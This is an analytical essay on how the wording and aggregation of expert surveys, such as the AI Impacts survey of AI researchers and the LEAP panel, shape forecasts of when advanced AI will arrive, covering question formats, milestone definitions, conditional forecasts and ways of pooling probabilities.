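The wording of a question can change a forecast by far more than two percentage points. Surveys use two kinds of questions to collect these forecasts. In a *fixed-years question*, respondents are given a date and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by then. In a *fixed-probabilities question*, they are given a probability and estimate the date by which the milestone is that likely to have been reached.

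Both questions are about the same curve, F, so the answers should agree. If your 50 percent date is 20 years away and someone asks how likely arrival is within 20 years, you should say 50 percent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI researchers gave later forecasts when asked fixed-years questions than when asked fixed-probability questions in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey.

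### How the survey works

The research group AI Impacts runs this survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that was 15 percent of the working email addresses.

The survey randomly assigned each person to one of two question formats. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents, the dates group, gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half, the probabilities group, gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

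The HLMI question received 1,714 answers, roughly 850 from each group. Random assignment makes groups of that size very similar in optimism, seniority and everything else, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the format. The survey kept each person in one format throughout to avoid confusing them, so the data can't show whether any individual would have contradicted themselves.

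### Two curves for one milestone

AI Impacts has published the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting:

| Years from October 2023 | Chance of HLMI, dates group | Chance of HLMI, probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

The dates group's curve reaches 50 percent at year 20 and 90 percent at year 50. The probabilities group's curve starts later and climbs more slowly, reaching 50 percent only at year 40. The two groups' answers imply different probabilities at year 20, so no single curve can fit both. A single curve could pass through the other four points, but it would have to stay at 10 percent from year 5 to year 10 and rise steeply from 50 to 90 percent between years 40 and 50.

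Comparing a median date with a median probability is fair and doesn't require assuming any shape for the curves. Anyone whose 50 percent date is 20 years away or sooner must give at least a 50 percent chance of arrival within 20 years. Half of the dates group gave such a date. If the format made no difference, half of the probabilities group would have given at least 50 percent for year 20, but at least half gave 30 percent or less.

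Averages would be much less useful than medians. The dates group's average wait for a 90 percent chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that also split people between the two formats, shows a milder effect. On one question, AI researchers who gave a year had a median of about 2050 and an average of 2074, while those who gave a probability had a median of 50 percent and an average of 44 percent.

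The median answers put HLMI twice as far away in the probabilities group as in the dates group, at 10 years instead of 5 for a 10 percent chance and 40 instead of 20 for a 50 percent chance. Grace and colleagues also got a factor of two when they fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached a 50 percent chance at 17 years for the dates group and 34 for the probabilities group.

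Those waits correspond to 2040 and 2057. The survey's headline date for HLMI, 2047, combines the two groups' answers. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift was still real, because both surveys used both formats, and even the later 2023 figure, 2057, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 2060.

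### How large the gap is elsewhere

Other parts of the data allow the same comparison. In the table, 15 percent of a group gave a wait no longer than the figure in the "boldest 15 percent" row, and 15 percent gave a wait no shorter than the figure in the "most cautious 15 percent" row. The survey's question about occupations, labeled FAOL for "full automation of labor", went to different respondents.

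| Milestone | Part of each group | Probability | Wait, dates group | Wait, probabilities group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Median | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI | Median | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| HLMI | Boldest 15 percent | 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| HLMI | Most cautious 15 percent | 10% | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL | Median | 10% | 40 years | 50 years |
| FAOL | Boldest 15 percent | 10% | 10 years | 10 years |

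The probabilities group's answers imply a wait between one and two times as long as the dates group's. For FAOL, among the respondents who expected it soonest, the two formats agree on when the chance reaches 10 percent but differ at higher probabilities. The 15 percent of the dates group who expected FAOL soonest gave it a 50 percent chance within 20 years and a 90 percent chance within 35. The corresponding 15 percent of the probabilities group gave it a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 60 percent chance within 50.

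The gap is wider for one individual occupation, retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50 percent. But about 85 percent of the people who gave dates thought the chance would reach 50 percent by then.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the effect also appeared among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who answered questions while the team was preparing its 2016 survey of AI researchers. Like the researchers, these workers consistently gave later forecasts when they supplied probabilities rather than dates. AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" at the time and hadn't seen the bias elsewhere. But the result counts against explanations that depend on the respondents' profession, such as scientists being reluctant to give high numbers.

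Answers still differ much more between people than between question formats. Even without the highest and lowest 15 percent of answers, the probabilities group gave chances of HLMI within 20 years ranging from 4 to 75 percent. A larger sample makes the median less sensitive to who happens to reply, but it doesn't reduce bias from the format.

### Possible explanations

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their answers towards a number they have just seen. In its crudest form, respondents would spread their answers across the scale whatever the milestone. The survey rules this out, because respondents shown almost the same dates gave median probabilities of 10, 30 and 50 percent for HLMI but 0, 2 and 10 percent for FAOL.

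The choice of dates may have a weaker effect on the answers. To detect it, a survey would have to offer different people different dates for the same milestone, perhaps 5, 10 and 20 years to some and 20, 40 and 80 to others, and compare their answers for year 20. The 2023 survey offered only one set of dates for each milestone.

People may also give overly narrow intervals when they have to supply the percentiles themselves. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, had some participants produce an interval for an uncertain quantity and others judge the probability that the quantity fell inside a given interval. The first group was overconfident, while the second showed almost no overconfidence.

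Juslin and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people recall a small sample of similar cases. Someone who remembers four cases and reports the lowest and highest as the limits of an interval will capture a fifth case only 60 percent of the time, because small samples tend to miss the extremes. Someone who counts how many remembered cases fall inside a given interval also makes errors, but they aren't biased in either direction.

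Narrow intervals may widen the survey gap at high probabilities, but they can't be its main cause. If they were, the dates group would put the 10 percent date too late and the 90 percent date too early, with the median about right, and the two groups' curves would cross near the middle. The HLMI curves don't, since the dates group is earlier at both 10 and 50 percent. In both groups, the wait for a 50 percent chance is also four times the wait for a 10 percent chance, so the dates group's answers are no closer together in proportion over that range. The boldest FAOL answers fit this explanation better, because in those answers the two formats agree at 10 percent and separate above it.

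*Reluctance to give extreme probabilities* would pull the probabilities group's answers towards 50 percent. It would make their high answers too low, as observed, but it would also make their low answers too high, which doesn't match the data. The dates group's curve goes from 10 percent at year 5 to 50 percent at year 20, so a straight line between those points gives about 23 percent at year 10. The probabilities group gave 10 percent for that year, which is further from 50 percent. Many respondents also gave extreme answers. At least half gave FAOL a 0 percent chance within 10 years, and more than a quarter gave 100 percent for the retail salesperson's job by 2073.

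Any explanation has to show why dates would be earlier, or probabilities lower, over most of the curve. One possibility is that people asked "In how many years?" imagine the milestone arriving and work out when, while people asked "How likely is it within 20 years?" think of what could prevent it. This fits the direction of the gap but remains a conjecture.

This conjecture would not be hard to check. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the team already tests its questions by having people talk through their reasoning as they take the survey. If people asked for probabilities mention more obstacles than people asked for dates, the conjecture would be much more plausible.

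### Which answers are more accurate?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the two formats equal weight in their preprint of the 2023 results because they don't know which is more accurate. Older research leans towards fixed values, which here means fixed years.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the same two formats in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. Participants chose between a bet on an uncertain quantity and a bet on a wheel whose chance of winning was visible. In one method, the wheel stayed the same and the value named in the first bet changed until the two bets seemed equally good. In the other, the value stayed the same and the wheel changed. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. Participants' answers were more accurate and precise, and less often broke the rule that cumulative probability can't fall as the value rises. This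 method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

Together with the work on intervals, this is a reason to give the later dates somewhat more weight. It is a weak reason, because neither experiment was about something that has never existed and would arrive decades from now.

Recent events seem to point the other way. AI Impacts carried out the next edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in the same month as the survey results.

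Judging the formats only by milestones that have already arrived favours the format that produces earlier dates, because a milestone that takes until 2060 can't yet count in favour of the later dates. A fairer test would take every milestone in the 2023 survey, work out the chance each format gave it of arriving by the end of 2026, and compare those chances with how many had arrived and how many hadn't.

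### Five percent or one in 15 million

The format can matter far more when probabilities are small. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, reports that the median was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" after seeing the chances of some other unlikely events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

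The experiment changed both the scale and the examples. According to AI Impacts, one of the examples was a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Such examples may help people who have no feel for tiny probabilities, or they may act as anchors that pull answers down. Testing the "one in X" scale without examples, and percentages with them, would separate the two effects.

Asking for a percentage introduces its own bias, because it leads people to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, thinks it unlikely that its respondents also wrote "5 percent" when they meant a much smaller chance. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent and felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which would be a strange way to express a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about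 the effects of very capable AI, and so had more opportunity to come across comparisons like the lightning figure, gave similar or slightly higher answers.

These are good arguments against the idea that people had a tiny number in mind and miswrote it. They are weaker if people had no number in mind and picked one that looked small on the scale they saw, such as 5 on a percentage scale or one in 15 million on a scale that starts with lightning deaths.

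The lower figure is also hard to defend. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it is a risk of about one in a billion per year. At that rate humanity could expect to survive for over a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. This suggests that the "one in X" format didn't simply correct a mistake, though it doesn't show that 5 percent is right. Grace adds that she knows of only one experiment that found the effect.

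For arrival dates, the question's format matters mainly in the early years of the forecast, when the probabilities are small. A format that changes an answer from 50 percent to 30 percent leaves the forecast broadly similar. But someone who gives a technology a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years might give a much lower figure on a scale that makes one in 10,000 as easy to write as one in 100.

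### When the answer isn't a probability

The forum post mainly discussed another survey by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of its panellists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. LEAP's report presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

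A predicted share of votes isn't the probability that the outcome will happen. Suppose one panellist is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" in 2030, because people will still disagree about what AI can do. Another thinks 30 percent is only the most likely share. Both answer 30 percent, but neither has said how likely they think slow progress is. The post gives the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might answer 100 percent, and one who thinks it is 49 percent likely might answer 0.

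One of the report's authors replied that LEAP used predicted votes because this lets the institute reward accurate answers, even though no outside fact will settle which description fits best. The author also defended treating the answers as the probability that a description would match best. That would work if panellists gave the average share they expected and the panel were going to be unanimous, because the average would then equal the probability, as it would for the volcano if people answered 51 and 49. The two can differ when the panel is divided. The institute later changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid".

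The post also objected that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option could raise people's expectations. The author answered that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Only a second version of the question, with a less ambitious lowest option, would show whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers. The author said LEAP was running tests of this general kind.

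### Better ways to ask

When a survey uses only one format, the gap still exists but readers can't see it. Müller and Bostrom asked for dates, while Mosca and Piani's survey on quantum computers asks for probabilities. If quantum experts respond to the format as AI researchers do, they would give earlier dates when asked for dates directly, and comparing the two surveys would mix differences of opinion with differences of format.

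Randomly assigning people to one of two formats, as in the AI Impacts survey, measures how much the format changes the answers. Giving each person both formats and letting them reconcile their answers would also show which format they trust after reflection. For example, someone who had put the 50 percent date 20 years away, and later gave a 30 percent chance of arrival within 20 years, would see both answers together and decide which to change.

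Asking each person in both formats takes longer, and some people will remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Varying which format comes first would show how much that matters. If starting with dates consistently produces earlier curves, the first question is still influencing the result.

It would also help to show respondents the curve that their answers imply, so that they could quickly correct it. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey entered numbers but never saw the curves that the researchers later fitted to them. One person gave a 90 percent chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of a later arrival or none from one in ten to one in 5,000.

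## How can forecasts by different people be compared and combined?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. Both forecasts run to the end of 2027, so the two groups seem to disagree sharply.

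The gap comes partly from three more years of evidence and partly from the choice of milestone. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, while HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. Someone who expects software to improve much faster than robots could accept both forecasts.

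### Milestones and conditions

Milestones that sound alike can be years apart in one person's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 as of April 2026. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI that can also replace the company's researchers is a harder milestone, and AI that can do every desk job is harder still. Readers can't tell much from Kokotajlo's date for any one of these about whether he disagrees with someone else's date for "AGI".

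Some milestones depend on the technology's effects as well as its capabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Two economists could therefore expect the same AI capabilities in the same years and still give very different dates by which transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, if they define it by an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

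Conditions can separate two dates in the same way. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If C is the condition, the overall probability is

F(t) = P(C) × F(t | C) + P(not C) × F(t | not C).

Suppose two people agree that a milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. They also agree that a slowdown is 30 percent likely. One publishes the conditional figure of 60 percent, which assumes no slowdown. The other publishes the overall figure of 45 percent (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). The first person's published median therefore falls before the end of 2027 and the second's falls after it, even though they agree on the underlying probabilities.

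"Assuming no slowdown" can also mean either that nobody is able to slow development or that nobody happens to. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that fast progress would alarm governments into a slowdown 60 percent of the time, while slow progress never would. If nobody were able to slow development, the chance of fast progress would be 50 percent. But among the futures in which no slowdown happens, only 29 percent have fast progress, because most of the futures with fast progress include a slowdown. Forecasters probably mean the first figure, but the usual notation for conditional probability refers to the second. The difference grows as people become more likely to slow development in response to fast progress.

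### Model results and overall judgements

The November update contains several dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Many build on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lifland and colleagues infer from the report that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
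| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that workers report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| The authors' overall view | Likely in 2027 |

Two people could quote the same article, one giving February 2027 and the other mid-2028, and seem to disagree by more than a year. Each of the first four dates follows from a particular set of assumptions, and only the last is a forecast that anyone holds.

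A model's date can also shift when its makers change the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model had relied on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. They considered this a weak basis, because it isn't clear what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They found two alternatives, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers, and preferred the second. Their own timelines shortened only slightly. Comparisons between people should use their overall judgements, and comparisons between models should use the same inputs where possible.

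### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey contains a much larger gap between two milestones that are supposed to be nearly identical.

| Milestone | 10 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent in the 2022 survey | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 1,714 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 774 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports newer answers than these, from the 2024 edition. In each of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the one for HLMI.

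Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, finds that the original method gives FAOL a 20 percent chance by 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50 percent. If the milestones were the same and the condition explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think science had at most about a 40 percent chance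 of avoiding a major disruption until 2051, and few people are that pessimistic.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by jobs in the sciences, with 77. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

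Another result from the same survey fits this explanation. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Their date for this specific, difficult task was three years later than their date for HLMI, the general milestone that should include it.

Some respondents may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by people who study such surveys, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly ruled out that requirement.

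People disagree about whether the two dates should match. Adamczewski thinks that in principle they should, and treats the questions as two ways of asking the same thing. An author of the LEAP report, replying to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, called the view that tasks equal occupations "reasonably disputed". The critic had attributed the 69-year gap essentially to the change from tasks to occupations, which overlooks the condition and the earlier questions. A job can be more than a list of tasks, since somebody has to decide which tasks matter and combine the results. That could justify a gap of some years, but 69 is hard to defend. Asking a random half of the FAOL group about all occupations before any particular ones would show how much of the gap comes from the question order.

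### Percentages that count people

The LEAP panel's 23 percent for "rapid" AI progress, mentioned in the previous section, was a forecast of the share of panellists who would vote for "rapid" in 2030. The critic compares it to a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the national vote, which doesn't give his chance of winning the election. That chance might be 70, 80 or 90 percent.

Getting from a vote share to a probability takes two more numbers. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a share b if it isn't. The average share that this panellist expects is

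s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If s is 23 percent, p is 16 percent for someone who expects the shares a and b to be 90 and 10 percent, 5 percent for someone who expects 80 and 20, and 28 percent for someone who expects 70 and 5. LEAP didn't ask for a or b in its question.

The critic raised the problem on 20 November 2025, and by 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report and public announcement. The new wording is accurate, but the probabilities still can't be recovered. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, so the average may mix two kinds of answer.

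Other surveys measure how many people expect something. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of the staff of Anthropic, an AI company, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If "expect" means giving at least a 50 percent chance, the average probability among US adults could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. It would be near 20 if those who expect the discovery give exactly 50 percent and everyone else gives zero, and near 70 if those who expect it are certain and everyone else gives just under 50. The same reasoning gives 46 to 96 percent for the staff. These ranges overlap, so the average probabilities might be close even though the shares are 52 points apart.

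Two such shares can be mistaken for points on F. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of a group of forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040. These shares show how the forecasters' own 50 percent dates are spread out. Possibly none of the forecasters would have given HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2040.

### From three answers to one curve

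Forecasts that do concern the same milestone can be combined into one. In the 2023 survey, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues turned these into a single curve in four steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three points.
2. Read off each person's probability for a given year.
3. Average those probabilities to get the pooled F for that year.
4. Repeat for every year, and find where the pooled curve crosses 10, 50 or 90 percent.

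The first step is necessary because people answered different questions, and only whole curves can be averaged across them. Half gave dates and half gave probabilities. Those who gave probabilities considered 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. The calendar years in the questions also differ between surveys from different years.

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). The parameter k sets its shape and θ stretches it over time. With k = 1, it is the constant-hazard curve described earlier. Two parameters can match two points, but they match a third only by chance. The median answers for HLMI put the 10, 50 and 90 percent dates 5, 20 and 50 years away. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90 percent after about 52 years, which is close enough to 50. For someone who says 10, 20 and 200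 years, a curve fitted the same way reaches 90 percent after about 35 years.

In practice, the fit minimises the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, so it doesn't have to pass through any of the points. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, this rule tended to produce a curve that matched two and was barely affected by the third, which was always the 10 or the 90 percent point.

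This happens because squared error treats a miss of 10 points the same everywhere on the scale. Moving a person from 50 to 40 percent costs the same as moving them from 90 to almost 100, even though the second change nearly eliminates the possibility of a late arrival. Adamczewski prefers the *log loss*,

−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. Measured from the lowest loss that each stated probability allows, a fitted 99.98 percent in place of 90 is about 26 times as bad as a fitted 40 percent in place of 50.

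Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. After these changes, the pooled curve hardly changed. Weibull and other standard distributions made little difference either. He suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with, but admits he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

So the assumed shape of the curve matters far less here than when a reader has only one threshold from one person. Three points already constrain each curve over the decades people were asked about, and the average includes hundreds of curves. The fitted curves are still not reliable individually, so a reader who wants to know what one respondent believes is better off using that person's three answers.

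### Three ways to pool probabilities

The choice of how to average the curves matters more. The obvious method is to take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Two alternatives are the median and the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

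The first two rows below are Adamczewski's examples. The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so the other rows include a third forecaster, who says 60 percent.

| Individual forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

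When the lowest of three forecasts drops from 1 to 0.1 percent, the mean falls by only 0.3 percentage points and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by more than half. Someone who says 0.1 percent is claiming to know a great deal more than someone who says 1 percent, and the geometric mean reflects that claim whether or not it is justified. This is an advantage if the person has good evidence and a drawback if they are overconfident.

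For this survey, the geometric mean fails for a simpler reason. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and many of the fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds them to 0 or 100. A single zero makes the product zero, however many people disagree. If one person says 0 and another says 100, the result is undefined.

Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers, for example by raising everything below 1 percent to 1 percent, but the result then depends largely on the choice of cap. With caps at roughly 10 and 90 percent, the geometric mean came close to the ordinary mean. In that sense, using the ordinary mean amounts to ignoring any confidence beyond 10 or 90 percent, which is odd in a survey that asks people for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

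That leaves the mean and the median. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median was lower than the mean for early years and higher for late ones. A minority of optimists pulls the mean up in the early years, and a minority of doubters pulls it down in the late years.

The pattern is most extreme for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gives very low probabilities and a few people give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts form two clusters, one near 0 and the other near 100 percent. The median is unstable in such a case. If 51 people say 2 percent and 49 say 98 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 49 percent. If two people change their forecasts from 2 to 98 percent, the median jumps to 98 percent and the mean rises only to 51 percent. The mean is more stable, but hardly anyone gives a forecast near it.

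Adamczewski chose the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He likes it partly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He believes this is a theorem but hasn't proved it. It holds for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. A person gives at least 30 percent by year 20 exactly when that person's 30 percent date is year 20 or sooner, so counting people by probability or by date gives the same totals. For an even number, the usual median is the midpoint between the two middle answers, and midpoints between probabilities may not correspond to midpoints between dates. Among hundreds of respondents, the difference is tiny.

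None of the three methods accounts for whether forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each sees a different experiment that favours success by 4 to 1. Each says 80 percent, so all three averages give 80 percent. But the two experiments together favour success by 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both people had seen the same experiment, 80 percent would be right. Respondents to a survey of AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, so averaging their forecasts is probably more accurate than multiplying their evidence together.

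### Averaging years

Averaging people's dates works badly. A forecast date can't be earlier than today but can be arbitrarily late, so one extreme answer can dominate the mean. If 99 people say 20 years and one says a million, the mean is about 10,000 years. If the group averaged probabilities instead, that one person could lower the mean for any given year by at most one percentage point.

In the survey this happened even at the 10 percent level. The mean answer for when FAOL would have a 10 percent chance was about 508,000 years away, while the median was 40 years. A single answer of "never" would make the mean infinite.

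### One headline for two milestones

Adamczewski combined his choices into a new summary of the 2023 survey. It pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and weights the two questions equally, although fewer people answered the FAOL question.

| Curve | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

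His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116.

The combined curve reaches 80 percent in 2103, before either of the separate ones. Merging the questions can't have caused this, because in 2103 the original HLMI curve is just under 80 percent and the FAOL curve just under 50, so their mean is a little under 65. Nearly all of the other 15 points must come from using the median, since the flexible curves make so little difference. In 2048 the difference is in the other direction, with Adamczewski's curve at 20 percent when the mean of the two original curves would be about 35. Using the median, a choice in which Adamczewski has very little confidence, therefore makes the summary look much more certain about the date than the original method would.

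He argues for merging the two results on practical grounds. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the survey, seven gave either date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. He argues that publishing two results lets readers pick the one that suits them, and that most people will remember only one anyway.

One objection is that if HLMI and FAOL are different milestones, 2073 is the date of neither. In a note, Adamczewski considers another objection. A purist might say that when answers depend this much on wording, expert opinion on the question is undefined or unstable, and averaging over wordings hides the problem. He replies that Grace and colleagues already merge the answers of people who gave dates with those of people who gave probabilities, and that anyone who rejects merging wordings should reject that too.

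The reply isn't fully convincing. Those two formats are by definition about the same curve, whereas tasks and occupations match only on a disputed reading. The HLMI answers are also conditional on undisrupted science and the FAOL answers aren't, so the merged curve is partly conditional. A better remedy for selective quotation is to put both dates in one sentence: an even chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task, and by 2116 of machines that can do every occupation. This is hardly longer than giving one date, and it shows readers how unsettled the answers are.

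### Three kinds of spread

A chart of a pooled forecast often has a shaded band around the curve, and bands that look alike can measure very different things.

*One person's uncertainty* is the spread of that person's own curve. The median answers for HLMI were 5 years until a 10 percent chance and 50 years until a 90 percent chance. Evidence about the technology would narrow this spread.

*Disagreement* is the spread between different people's forecasts. In Adamczewski's merged data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation between 1 and 60 percent by 2048, and between 25 and 100 percent by 2103. Part of this spread comes from respondents answering differently worded questions. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10 percent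 said "a lot".

*Sampling error* is the uncertainty about a group's average that comes from asking only some of its members. Grace and colleagues estimated it with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples from the respondents, recomputes the average each time, and records how much it varies. Sampling error shrinks as the number of respondents grows. If individual answers for some year have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 1,714 answers has a standard error of only 0.7 points, and its 95 percent interval extends about 1.4 points either side. An interval containing 95 percent of the *individual* curves would cover almost the whole chart.

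The band on the HLMI chart was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and that the forecasts hadn't converged. An unrepresentative sample can also produce a narrow band. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a survey with a different mix of countries could produce a different date with an equally narrow band.

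Pooling by the mean mixes the first two kinds of spread, each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. If nobody gives any weight to "never", the variance of the pooled arrival date is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For example, if two people each have a standard deviation of 10 years, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2055, the pooled standard deviation is √(100 + 100), or about 14 years, and half of the variance comes from disagreement. A single person who was unsure between the two views could hold exactly the same curve, and none of its variance would come from disagreement between people. Readers need the individual curves, or at least a range like Adamczewski's, to tell these cases apart.

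### Putting two forecasts on a common footing

Two published forecasts become comparable in five steps:

1. Write out the milestone, date, probability, conditions, forecaster and date of statement for each.
2. Check whether one milestone includes the other. If it does, the harder one can't be more probable by the same date.
3. Move both to one date, using the rule that F never falls.
4. Put both under the same conditions.
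5. Turn both numbers into the same kind of quantity, such as a probability or a share of people.

A pair from autumn 2026 shows how far this gets. Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs.

| Part | AI Futures Project | Anthropic's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI able to do at least 80 percent of the respondent's current work |
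| Date | Before 2028 | By 2030 |
| Number | 35–65 percent, a probability | Over half of staff and 5 percent of US workers, shares of people |
| Conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown, at least for the superhuman AI researcher | None in the key findings |
| Whose belief | Six authors | Anthropic staff and US workers |
| Published | 10 November 2026 | 16 October 2026 |

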